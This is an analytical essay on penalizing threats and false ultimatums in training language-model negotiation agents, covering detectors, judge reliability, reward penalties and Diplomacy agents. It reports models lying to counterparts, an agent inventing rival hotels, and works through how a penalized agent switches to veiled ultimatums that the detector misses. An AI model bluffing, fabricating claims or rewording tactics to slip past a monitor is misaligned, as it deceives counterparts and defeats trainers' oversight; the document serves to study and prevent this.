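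That last exclusion matters because the two agents buy from a shared supply, and if they ask for more than there is, both get nothing. An agent that points this out may just be helping to avoid a mistake. By contrast, in one round that the judge labeled as threatening, an agent proposed to cause the shortage itself: it offered to buy six units of a resource if its partner committed to buying four, and said it would otherwise buy ten.

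A trainer would need to change this rule in two ways. It combines threats with ultimatums, which need separate labels. It also leaves the judge to decide what "coercive" means. More specific questions would leave less room for interpretation:

- Does the speaker convey that it will do something if the counterpart refuses?
- Would that leave the counterpart worse off than if the talks had never begun, counting anything owed under existing contracts?

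If both answers are yes, the message is a threat. For an ultimatum, the judge would ask whether the speaker presents an offer as final and says that refusal ends the talks. The rule also has to cover the last round of a simulation with a fixed number of rounds, where every offer is final however the agent describes it.

### Threats that the speaker only implies

Experiments with people suggest that the rule should cover implied threats, even though they are harder to label than open ones.

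*Hot or cold*, by Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people negotiated by computer with a simulated counterpart (designs described by Krakovsky, 2012, in an article for Stanford's business school). In the first experiment, participants received either angry or neutral messages and rated how threatening they were. People conceded more to an angry counterpart because they saw an implied threat in the anger, so the counterpart didn't have to say what would happen if they refused.

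The second experiment compared anger with an explicit threat. Every participant played a seller and believed the buyer was another person, but the buyer was a program that sent prepared messages over six rounds of offers. In one condition it complained that the seller's offer was getting on its nerves, and in the other it wrote "Take it or leave it." Out of a possible 16 concessions, sellers made a little over 14 when the angry messages came late in the negotiation and about 15.5 when the threats did. Both kinds of message were less effective when sent earlier.

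The researchers attribute the difference to poise. Sellers saw the threatening buyer as more in control of its feelings and therefore more likely to mean what it said, whereas an angry buyer might have spoken on impulse. In a follow-up study, participants also rated threatening negotiators as more likable than angry ones.

An implied threat works when the listener infers a consequence and believes the speaker would go through with it. Timing also seems to affect belief. Sinaceur and Neale (2005) studied how implicitness and timing change the effect of a threat in *Not All Threats are Created Equal*. Krakovsky reports that in earlier research the pair found late threats more effective than early ones, which people tend to dismiss as posturing.

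These results are a reason not to use hostility as a sign of a threat. A judge model that looks for an angry tone will find the angry version, which gets fewer concessions, and may miss the calm version, which gets more. The results also apply to ultimatums at least as much as to threats, since "Take it or leave it" is an ultimatum under the definitions used here. These experiments can't show whether language models respond to poise as people do.

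### Nine messages and three detectors

Suppose the agent is the bicycle buyer, who can pay up to 100, and its trainer wants to penalize threats and false ultimatums. The word list contains "final offer", "take it or leave it" and "or I'll". The table shows the result each detector could give, assuming the judge models read every message correctly.

| What the message is | Message | Word list | Judge reading only the text | Judge that also knows the reservation prices |
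|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | "Sell at 70, or I'll report you to the tax office." | Flagged | Threat | Threat |
| Veiled threat | "Your shop has lovely reviews. I'd hate to spoil them over 10 dollars." | Missed | Threat, if the judge takes the hint | Threat, if the judge takes the hint |
| True deadline | "My train leaves at six, so I need an answer by then." | Not flagged | Not a threat, truth unknown | Not a threat, truth unknown |
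| Invented rival | "Another seller has the same bicycle for 68." | Not flagged | Not a threat, truth unknown | Not a threat, truth unknown |
| Honest final offer | "100 is my final offer, and I'm going home if you say no." | Flagged | Ultimatum, truth unknown | Honest ultimatum |
| False ultimatum (the buyer would go on to pay 80) | "70 is my final offer, and I'm going home if you say no." | Flagged | Ultimatum, truth unknown | Possibly false ultimatum |
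| Genuine ultimatum below the limit (the buyer would leave) | "70 is my final offer, and I'm going home if you say no." | Flagged | Ultimatum, truth unknown | Possibly false ultimatum |
| False limit | "I can't go above 70." | Not flagged | Claim about a limit, truth unknown | False claim about a limit |
| Reassurance | "This isn't a take it or leave it offer. What would suit you?" | Flagged | Harmless | Harmless |

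The word list flags five messages, and the trainer wanted to penalize only two of those. It also misses the veiled threat.

Knowing the reservation prices doesn't help a judge detect threats, because whether something is a threat doesn't depend on what the buyer can afford. It also doesn't help the judge check claims about a train to catch or a rival seller. The judge could check those only if the trainer also gave it the rest of the agent's instructions, including whether there is a train.

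If a buyer's limit is 100, a final offer of 100 can't be false, because the buyer can't accept a higher price. A final offer of 70 might be false, but the prices alone aren't enough to tell. A judge that called every final offer below the limit false would wrongly penalize buyers who meant it. The only way to tell whether a buyer meant it is to replay the conversation with the seller refusing the offer.

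### Why deployment is harder than simulation

In a simulation, the trainer sets the agent's limit and can give it to the judge. Without that limit, a reader can catch a false ultimatum only when the buyer backs down after the seller refuses. Backing down doesn't prove the ultimatum was false, though, since the seller may have added a lock to the deal in the meantime.

A detector that reads only the text will find the false ultimatums that failed and miss the ones that worked. Penalizing an agent on that basis could make matters worse, because the agent could avoid the penalty by never backing down and would then lose deals that both sides wanted.

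After deployment, the trainer may have no exact limit to give the judge. An owner might tell the agent to pay "around 100, or more if the tires are new," and change the figure halfway through the talks. A marketplace that monitors both sides may not know either party's limit. Nobody can restart a conversation with a real seller, either, to see what the agent would have done.

The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Deal with Threats* recommends that negotiators respond to a threat by asking questions, because it may reflect a real need or constraint, though some threats are mostly bluff. A judge model reading a finished transcript can't ask questions. A company that runs its own agent can still compare the agent's final offers with the budget it set and review those below it, but outsiders can mostly only count ultimatums without knowing which are false.

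### How well judge models agree with people

Before using a judge model's labels as a penalty, a trainer should compare them with labels from people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in some detail for lying. They had 13 language models negotiate with one another in three scenarios adapted from business school courses. One scenario covered only price, and the other two covered several terms.

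Their lie judge received both sides' private instructions and treated them as the truth. It counted invented facts and false claims about the speaker's limits, the speaker's alternatives or the rules, but not vague remarks such as saying the budget is tight. By this definition, "I can't go above 70" is a lie if the buyer can pay 100. "70 is my final offer" is less clear because it is about what the buyer will do next, which the instructions may not settle. A good lie judge could therefore miss many false ultimatums.

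A second judge read only the transcript and rated each negotiator's reputation on five qualities, including integrity and collaboration. Its instructions capped the collaboration score at 35 out of 100 if threats or ultimatums dominated, but it had no way to treat honest final offers differently from false ones. The overall score is too coarse to use as a penalty on threats. It averaged all five qualities, so a negotiator could make up for threats with good manners, and in the price scenario the 13 models' average scores all fell within about three points of each other.

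Neither judge saw the names of the models it rated. This blinding prevents a judge from scoring a model on its name or past results. A judge might still recognize the style of its own model family, so Zhu and colleagues compared eight judge models on the same transcripts. GPT judges counted about 0.06 more lies per message for GPT models than comparison with other judges would predict, while Grok judges counted about 0.08 fewer for Grok models.

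The researchers describe these effects as small, and removing the same-family scores moved no model by more than two places in the rankings. But GPT-5's measured rate was 0.23 lies per message, so an error of 0.06 would be about a quarter of it. An error that large could matter if a trainer subtracts reward for every lie. A judge from the agent's own family might be too harsh or too lenient, and the trainer should check which.

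To test the judges' accuracy, two people independently scored 96 transcripts without seeing the judges' answers. The best lie judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the two people's lie counts. The correlation between the two people's counts was 0.64. GPT-5's higher correlation doesn't show that it was better than a person, because averaging two people's counts removes some of their individual errors. Its score may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose it for doing best of eight judges on these same transcripts.

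Other judges did far worse. Claude Opus 4.5's judgments had a correlation of only 0.25 with the people's lie counts, but 0.69 with their reputation scores. So a trainer can't assume that a model that judges one tactic well will judge another well.

The correlation compares only the number of lies that the judge and the people found in a transcript. Both could find two lies but disagree about which sentences were lies. If the penalty applies to particular messages, the trainer has to check whether the judge and the people agree about each message.

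With those cautions, the measured rates differ widely. These are lies per 100 messages for five of the models, all of which date from 2025:

| Model | All scenarios | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |

Many models lied more when they negotiated only over price. o4-mini-high had the largest increase, from 6 lies per 100 messages to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies more on claims nobody can check, such as costs and outside quotes. Gemini 3 Pro lied less in price-only negotiations, so a trainer can't predict an agent's rate in one kind of negotiation from its rate in another.

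Few researchers have tested judges on threats specifically. In *Talk is Cheap*, people labeled 40 rounds and found threatening language in two, while the judge model found it in three. Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With these counts, the judge must have flagged both rounds that people had flagged, plus one more. That is a good result, but it rests on two threats. A judge that misses a third of all threats would still find both of them almost half the time.

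A trainer can avoid this problem by collecting two samples. One should contain many likely threats, perhaps from agents instructed to make them, to measure how many the judge catches. The other should be a random sample of ordinary messages, to measure how many harmless ones the judge flags.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Li and colleagues compared small judge models with three experts on 128 Diplomacy messages. Models that received only a question did poorly. Adding the written definitions helped, and adding examples helped most. These choices mattered more than the choice of model. The models' labels matched the experts' better than crowd workers' labels from earlier research did.

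Even experts don't fully agree. Agreement among Li and colleagues' three experts was 0.68 on a similar scale. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) sorted bargaining strategies into 12 categories and reported agreement of 0.67 among three annotators and an average of 0.62 between the model and the annotators. If people often disagree about whether something is a threat, better judge models won't solve the problem, so the trainer should first make the rule clearer.

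### When half the penalties are wrong

A detector can have low error rates and still penalize many messages that are not threats. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages and 50 of them are threats. The detector catches 90% of the threats, or 45, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 messages, or about 48. About half of the penalties therefore fall on messages that are not threats.

This happens because harmless messages outnumber threats by 19 to 1, and the imbalance can easily be greater. The judge in *Talk is Cheap* found threatening language in 2.4% of 2,880 rounds. At that rate, 24 of every 1,000 rounds would contain a threat, and the same detector would flag about 22 of them along with 49 harmless rounds, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. Successful training lowers that share further. Once the agent makes only 10 threats per 1,000 messages, the detector flags 9 of them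 and about 50 harmless messages.

Training can still work when some penalties are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless messages, and each flagged message receives a penalty of p. The agent then loses 0.9p on average for a threat and 0.05p for a harmless message, so it still has a strong reason to avoid threats. If the errors are random, they mostly add noise to the reward and slightly encourage the agent to write fewer messages.

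Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 48 of 950 harmless messages, and 45 of those flags fall on the 60 messages that are honest final offers. The error rate across all harmless messages is only 5%, but an honest final offer has a 75% chance of being penalized, nearly the same as a threat. The agent will learn to stop stating its true limit. A trainer should therefore measure the error rate separately for honest final offers, true deadlines and plain refusals, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one of these groups is high.

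Requiring two judges to agree before flagging a message would help if their mistakes were unrelated. With the same error rates, the pair would catch about 41 of the 50 threats and wrongly flag only two or three messages. But if both judges mistake honest final offers for threats, the second will add little.

Detector errors also distort the count after training. In the original example, the detector flagged about 93 messages. If the agent then stopped making threats altogether, the detector would still flag 50 out of every 1,000 messages, and it would look as though more than half of the threats remained. A trainer who knows the error rates can correct for this. If f is the share of messages flagged, the true share of threats is

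t = (f − 0.05) / 0.85

which gives 5% before training and zero afterward. The correction only works if the error rates stay the same, and they may not, because a penalized agent changes how it writes. People need to label a fresh sample of the trained agent's messages to find out whether its threats have disappeared or only become harder for the judge to recognize.

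## Setting the penalty and predicting what the agent will do

Once a detector can find most threats or false ultimatums, the trainer has to decide how much reward to subtract from a flagged dialogue. If the penalty is too small, the agent will still get more reward by using the tactic than by avoiding it. A penalty large enough to stop the tactic will make the agent switch to whatever then yields the most reward, which may be a version of the same tactic that the detector misses. A trainer who knows roughly how much reward each tactic yields and how often the detector flags it can predict much of this before training starts.

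### The penalized reward

A simple penalized reward is

R = U − λC

where U is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero without a deal. C is 1 if the detector flags the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.2, a buyer whose flagged ultimatum drives the seller away scores −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for leaving quietly.

A tactic's average penalty is λ multiplied by the rate at which the detector flags it, so a tactic that the detector usually misses receives little penalty on average even when λ is high.

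### Four ways to bargain for a bicycle

Suppose the buyer negotiates with many sellers and can take one of four approaches. It can make an open ultimatum ("70 is my final offer, and I'm leaving if you refuse"), even though it would pay 80. It can veil the same false ultimatum ("I've said 70. I should probably get going"). It can honestly state its limit of 100 when a seller asks for more. Or it can bargain plainly by talking about the worn tires and the price of similar bicycles. The figures below are hypothetical, and the averages count failed negotiations as zeros.

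| Approach | Average U | Flag rate | R at λ = 0.05 | R at λ = 0.2 | R at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ultimatum | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Veiled ultimatum | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Honest limit | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain bargaining | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.4725 | 0.465 | 0.445 |

Adding a penalty of λ = 0.2 changes the highest-earning strategy from the open ultimatum to the veiled one. Every dialogue would still contain a false ultimatum, but the trainer might conclude that the penalty had worked, because the flag rate would drop from 90% to 20% while the agent's share of the surplus barely changed.

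The veiled ultimatum overtakes the open one when 0.56 − 0.2λ > 0.60 − 0.9λ, which means λ above about 0.057. Plain bargaining overtakes the veiled ultimatum only when 0.475 − 0.05λ > 0.56 − 0.2λ, which means λ above about 0.57. Between these two values, the penalty only changes how the agent words its ultimatums.

Honest limits start to earn less than plain bargaining much sooner, once λ passes about 0.06, because the detector misclassifies half of them as ultimatums. No value of λ can make the honest limit the best approach here, since the veiled ultimatum earns more and the detector flags it less often.

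A better detector would help more than a higher penalty. If it flagged 60% of veiled ultimatums instead of 20%, plain bargaining would be the agent's best option once λ reached about 0.16. If it also flagged only 5% of honest limits, stating an honest limit would be the best option once λ reached about 0.12.

A trainer can estimate real figures by instructing the untrained model to take each approach in a few hundred simulated negotiations. The prediction will still be rough, because the agent can mix approaches, invent new ones and get better at them with practice. The agent also can't learn an approach it never tries. At λ = 0.2, plain bargaining also beats the open ultimatum, so an agent that hardly ever writes veiled ultimatums might settle on plain bargaining.

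### A fixed penalty or a cap

A fixed λ sets a price for the tactic. Some trainers may find it easier to say how often they would tolerate it. They can set a cap d on the flag rate and let software adjust the penalty after each batch of dialogues:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(f − d))

Here f is the flag rate in the latest batch and η (eta) controls how quickly λ changes. The penalty rises while the agent's flag rate is above the cap and falls while it is below.

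Suppose the bicycle buyer's trainer caps the flag rate at 10%. The penalty λ soon passes 0.057, and the agent switches to veiled ultimatums. The detector flags 20% of those, so λ keeps rising until it reaches about 0.57, where veiled ultimatums and plain bargaining earn the same reward after the penalty. If the agent then makes a veiled ultimatum in a third of its negotiations and bargains plainly in the rest, its flag rate is exactly 10% and its average U is about 0.50. In practice, it may alternate between the two approaches as λ moves around 0.57.

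The cap limits flags rather than ultimatums. With a cap of 20%, λ would stop rising once the agent adopted veiled ultimatums, and the agent could use one in every negotiation without exceeding the cap.

A cap can also be too strict. The detector wrongly flags 5% of plain bargaining, so the agent can't meet a cap of 3% by bargaining in any of these four ways. λ would then rise without limit, and above λ = 9.5 the agent would do better to leave every negotiation immediately. A trainer who uses a cap should therefore set it above the detector's false-flag rate and put a ceiling on λ.

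A fixed penalty is easier to study because the reward function stays the same throughout training. Someone testing whether penalties work would learn more from several runs at different fixed values than from one run with a cap, since the runs would show at what penalty the agent changes its approach.

### When only some of the pressure is measurable

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who does several tasks when only some are measurable. One of their examples is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics of the idea expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

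In their model, the size of the best bonus for basic skills depends on this expression, the numerator of a longer formula:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs of effort, and measures how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The bonus should be smaller when it displaces more effort on thinking skills. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger.

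Likewise, the benefit of a penalty on open ultimatums is the harm from the ultimatums it removes minus the harm from whatever replaces them. If the agent replaces each open ultimatum with a veiled one that is just as harmful, the benefit is zero.

A teacher has to choose between tasks because time is limited, whereas a language model can write a threat and a false claim in the same message with no extra effort. Tactics can still replace each other in a negotiation because the surplus is limited. For example, once a seller whose minimum price is 60 has come down to 61, more pressure can gain the buyer at most 1. But some tactics may work better together. An invented rival seller makes a false ultimatum more believable, so an agent that stops making false ultimatums might have less use for invented rivals. Only testing the trained agent can show which effect is stronger.

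Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by weakening the incentives for competing ones. They show that a fixed wage can be best for a home contractor when punctuality is measurable but other essential qualities, such as attention to detail, are not. A trainer could do something similar by giving no extra reward for a share of the surplus above one half. An ultimatum that raised the buyer's share from 0.5 to 0.75 would then earn the buyer no extra reward. But the agent would also have no reason to get a better price by honest means.

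The fixed wage works in their model because the contractor will do some good work without a bonus. The closest equivalent in training is the agent's initial behavior. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from moving far from its starting model. Tabacof and Joglekar gave this penalty a weight of 0.04. The KL penalty helps only if the starting model bargains acceptably, because an agent that already bluffs would tend to keep bluffing.

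### Penalizing a message or a dialogue

If the penalty applies once per dialogue, an agent that has already made one ultimatum can make five more without further penalty. Penalizing each flagged message avoids this, though the agent could then pack several threats into one long message.

False flags also accumulate in long negotiations. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, a dialogue in which the agent writes ten harmless messages has a 40% chance of at least one flag. The average penalty is 0.4λ if it is applied once per dialogue and 0.5λ if it is applied to each flagged message. In both cases the agent can reduce the penalty by settling sooner, which usually means making concessions.

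Another option is to penalize the share of messages that contain the tactic. Tabacof and Joglekar did this for messages that software couldn't parse. The agent could reduce this penalty by sending extra messages without threats, since one threat is 50% of a two-message conversation but only 10% of a ten-message one.

Their results also show how much depends on the definition of an offense. They trained one version of their smallest seller with ten times the usual learning rate. In testing, 91.6% of its turns leaked a fragment of computer code into the text that the buyer read. But only 2.8% of its turns failed to parse, so the penalty for parse failures would have averaged about 0.001 per negotiation and missed most of the leaks.

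### Discarding flagged dialogues and comparing groups

A trainer could also discard flagged dialogues instead of penalizing them. The difference is easiest to see in group-relative methods such as GRPO, which most of the language-model studies here use. For each negotiation in a group, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is positive if training will make the agent's messages there more probable and negative if less:

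advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

The following group has four dialogues, two of which contain flagged ultimatums:

| U | Flagged | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with λ = 0.4 | Advantage after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Yes | +1.34 | −0.45 | None |
| 0.6 | Yes | +0.45 | −1.34 | None |
| 0.5 | No | −0.45 | +1.34 | +1.00 |
| 0.4 | No | −1.34 | +0.45 | −1.00 |

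The penalty makes the agent less likely to make ultimatums. If we instead discard the dialogues that contain ultimatums, the agent learns only which of the two plain dialogues was better. This neither reinforces nor discourages ultimatums, so the agent could keep a habit of making them from earlier training.

Discarding dialogues can also distort what the agent practices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* warns that throwing out dialogues that became too long for the software would bias training toward short negotiations. Flagged dialogues probably aren't typical either. If an agent makes ultimatums mostly to stubborn sellers, discarding those dialogues would leave it practicing mainly with easy sellers.

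In group-relative methods, a penalty has no effect when the detector flags every dialogue in a group, because it lowers each reward and the group average by the same λ. Training still makes the most profitable ultimatum in the group more probable. If the dialogues also have the same U, the agent learns nothing from that group.

This can happen often. If the detector flags 90% of dialogues, it would flag all eight in 43% of groups of eight, the size used in the bilateral trade study. Raising λ doesn't help in these groups, because the penalty cancels whatever its size. Each group needs at least one dialogue without an ultimatum for comparison. Larger groups would be more likely to include one. Training the agent to imitate examples of plain bargaining before the penalty starts would also help.

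Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a small penalty can have a strong effect when the deals in a group are similar and a weak one when they vary widely. Suppose four dialogues all have a U of 0.5 and the detector flags one. That dialogue's advantage is about −1.7 whether λ is 0.2 or 0.01, because the penalty is the only difference within the group. The thresholds in the bicycle example assume an agent that maximizes its average reward, so the real ones will probably differ under a group-relative method.

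### What the agent gets for no deal

The value of an ultimatum depends on what the agent gets if the counterpart refuses. Suppose the bicycle buyer can reliably get a U of 0.5 by plain bargaining, or can offer 70 and leave if the seller refuses. If no deal scores 0, the ultimatum does better on average when sellers accept it more than 67% of the time. If no deal scores −0.3, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's study, sellers must accept it more than 76% of the time.

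A low score for no deal discourages genuine ultimatums. It discourages bluffs less, because an agent that backs down can still make a deal. Combining the low score with a penalty on all ultimatums may produce an agent that gives in to anyone who holds out.

Tabacof and Joglekar's fastest-changing seller held out even though ending without a deal scored −0.3. After training, it closed 87.6% of its negotiations, down from 93.9%, and in the failed ones it repeated much the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns. But the average value of its completed contracts rose from 0.469 to 0.582, which raised its overall score from 0.422 to 0.473. On these figures, the score for no deal would have had to be about −1.1 to cancel the gain. This seller improved mainly against a buyer related to the ones it trained against, so it had probably learned how long those particular buyers would put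 up with holding out.

Scoring no deal at zero causes a different problem when some negotiations should fail. In about 35% of the scenarios in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, no price suited both sides. In these scenarios, the agent earned nothing for its bargaining whether it walked away or accepted a price at which it lost money, so the reward gave it no direct reason to prefer walking away.

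The researchers trained two sizes of model, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. When no price suited both sides, the smaller model sold at a loss in 4% of negotiations before training. Imitation reduced this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Against o3-mini, a buyer the model had not trained with, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The larger model rarely sold at a loss at any stage.

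When a good deal was possible, the larger model, acting as the seller, reached one with GPT-4.1 in 97.3% of negotiations before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. The model learned to hold out during imitation, then learned to close deals during reinforcement learning. The researchers blame the reward for the second change, because the model could earn something by closing a deal but never by walking away.

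This explanation fits the larger seller better than the smaller buyer. By the reported figures, the smaller buyer closed 69.8% of its possible deals with GPT-4.1 both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share of the surplus halved, from 40.8% to 20.4%. Other parts of the reward may have contributed. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points were for valid commands and consistent offers, and an agent that accepts early has fewer chances to make a mistake.

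An agent penalized for pressure can easily avoid making an ultimatum by accepting a bad offer. A trainer should therefore score a bad acceptance below a sensible refusal, as the researchers propose. A penalty for exceeding the budget nearly ended overspending by Liu and colleagues' buyer. But overspending is much easier to penalize than an ultimatum, because software can detect it without error and the buyer can't disguise it.

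### Penalties and style rewards in trained negotiators

Researchers have used other rewards to make negotiation agents softer, tougher or better behaved. None of the three examples here included a penalty for threats or ultimatums, but each gives some evidence of how agents respond to a change in reward.

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (*Prosocial or Selfish?*, 2018) trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. The agents exchanged only lists of clauses, and each clause helped or harmed each side by a different amount. Every agent scored −0.5 if there was no deal. For a deal, selfish agents scored the contract's value to them. Prosocial agents also scored −0.5 if the deal left either side without a gain, or if it could have been changed to benefit one side without hurting the other.

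The researchers then had 38 people negotiate with the agents:

| Agent | Training partner | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The penalty on one-sided and wasteful deals barely lowered the prosocial agents' scores, and the people did much better. The prosocial agents may even have scored higher than the selfish ones. The researchers counted wins only among completed deals. If the scores also cover only completed deals, the prosocial agents averaged 0.51 to 0.53 per negotiation and the selfish ones 0.43 to 0.44.

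Both the reward and the training partner affected the agents' performance. When the two kinds of prosocial agent negotiated with each other, the one that had trained with a selfish partner outscored the other by 0.17. A value of λ that works with one training partner may therefore be too high or too low with another.

In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues replaced the reward with a judge model's rating of the agent's style. They gave GPT-3 three example negotiations with short explanations, then had it answer yes or no to whether each new negotiation fit the style. The agent's points didn't count at all, as if λ were so large that U no longer mattered. The agents negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls, as in the 2017 experiments by Lewis and colleagues.

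| Style | Definition | Agent's points minus partner's | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never repeats a proposal | +0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than its partner | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than its partner | +2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | +1.36 | 82% |

Agents can learn a style from a judge's labels, but what they learn depends on whether the label describes a tactic or a result. The competitive agent had a bigger lead over its partner than the stubborn agent did and reached more deals, so repeating a demand wasn't the best way to win. The push-over agent was rewarded only when it lost. A trainer who penalizes "aggressive" negotiations may get a similar agent if the judge treats a good price as evidence of aggression.

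Not everyone wants a gentler agent. In a small pilot by Kwon and colleagues, four of ten people chose styles such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious for their own agent. Owners like these would probably set λ lower than their counterparts would like.

The example closest to a commercial product comes from Fliggy, a travel platform owned by Alibaba. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained an agent to ask hotel managers to lower their room prices. Their method, REPO, starts with a score from a model trained on human preferences. A judge model then deducts points for specific faults, including:

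- 5 points for ignoring a manager's anger, or for failing to push a calm manager for a lower price
- 20 points for offering services outside the agent's job, or for agreeing to a price above its limit
- 30 points for treating silence as agreement, or for continuing to bargain after the manager has agreed

So the judge penalizes too little pressure as well as some kinds of excess. Software also checks for faults such as mixed languages and overly long replies.

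REPO scales the preference score by these points instead of subtracting them from it. A 20-point deduction turns a score of 2.0 into 1.6 and a score of −1.0 into −1.2. This keeps training stable, but it also means that a very persuasive reply with a fault can still beat a faultless one that scored 1.5. If a trainer scaled U in the same way, a threat that ended in no deal would go unpenalized, because U would already be zero.

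In 30 real conversations, human experts rated the REPO agent 4.63 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the original model and 4.30 for one trained with GRPO. Of 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes in them, the REPO agent fixed 75.6% with no remaining problems, compared with 44.4% for GRPO. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the deductions, because the methods also differed in other ways.

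In one of the replies that Zhuang and colleagues present as better than the human-written answer, the agent tells a manager that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices." The agent is instructed not to make things up and told that it knows only the target price and the current price. The judge's published list of faults has no deduction for inventing competitors.

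## Honesty constraints and retaliation in Diplomacy agents

A penalty changes what an agent learns, but a developer can instead restrict what the finished agent may say or do, for example by blocking messages that contradict its plans. Other players can also discourage misconduct by punishing an agent that breaks its word. Researchers have tried both approaches in the board game Diplomacy to prevent lies and broken promises, but none of them penalized threats. Their results are still relevant to such a penalty because the prospect of retaliation kept some of these agents honest, and announcing such retaliation is a threat.

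### Promises that don't bind

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They compete for 34 regions called supply centers, and a player who gains 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders for their armies and fleets, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Evenly matched units block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs another player's unit to support the attack.

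Players therefore make promises all the time, and the rules enforce none of them. England can promise to support a French army into Belgium and then take Belgium for itself. France finds out only when everyone's orders take effect.

But France does find out, so it can retaliate. In the bicycle sale, a seller who gives in to a false final offer of 70 never learns that the buyer would have paid 80. Diplomacy also gives players ways to hurt each other, unlike bargaining simulations in which the worst outcome is a failed sale.

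### Contracts between agents

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned Diplomacy by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, but could not communicate. The researchers froze the agents' learning and added software for negotiating contracts under one of two protocols. A contract limits the moves each of two agents may make on the next turn.

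Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace. Neither agent may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent proposes peace if it estimates, by simulating the next turn, that it is more likely to win with the contract than without it. The contract takes effect if both agents propose it.

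Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent can offer every other agent one contract that lists the exact orders for both sides' units. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal if they choose the same one. An agent has to compete for its partner's choice, so a one-sided offer will probably fail. To find offers that suit both sides, the agents look for contracts with a high value of

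(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning with the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. A contract that adds 3 percentage points to each agent's chances scores 9, while one that adds 6 points for one agent and 1 for the other scores only 6.

At first, the software made every agent keep its contracts. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol. Each comparison covered 10,000 games. The advantage grew with the number of negotiating agents, since each of them had more possible partners.

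### Breaking contracts and punishing it

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, and compared several types:

| Agent | What it does with its own contracts | What it does when a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Moves as if it had no contract | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on as before |
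| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Makes no more contracts with that agent |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Tries to lower that agent's chance of winning |

Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators. Conditional Deviators did better still, winning two to three times as often. They assumed their partners would keep the contract, which made the partners' moves easier to predict and exploit.

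Sanctioning Agents respond to a breach by choosing moves that maximize

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning and Vⱼ is the contract-breaker's. With α at 1, the value used in the experiments, taking a percentage point from the contract-breaker is worth as much as gaining one. This resembles the penalized reward R = U − λC, but the loss falls on a different agent. A trainer's penalty affects only the agent in training. Retaliation makes a breach less profitable in the game itself, so it can also discourage agents whose own trainers don't mind broken promises.

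Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and in some mixes of players they won more often than the Deviators. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defense. When they outnumbered the Deviators, each Deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. This defense depends on how many players use it, though, and a company that trains a single negotiation agent can't count on most of its counterparts to punish bad behavior.

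### A contract-breaker that waits

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so it provokes retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it acts like a Conditional Deviator.

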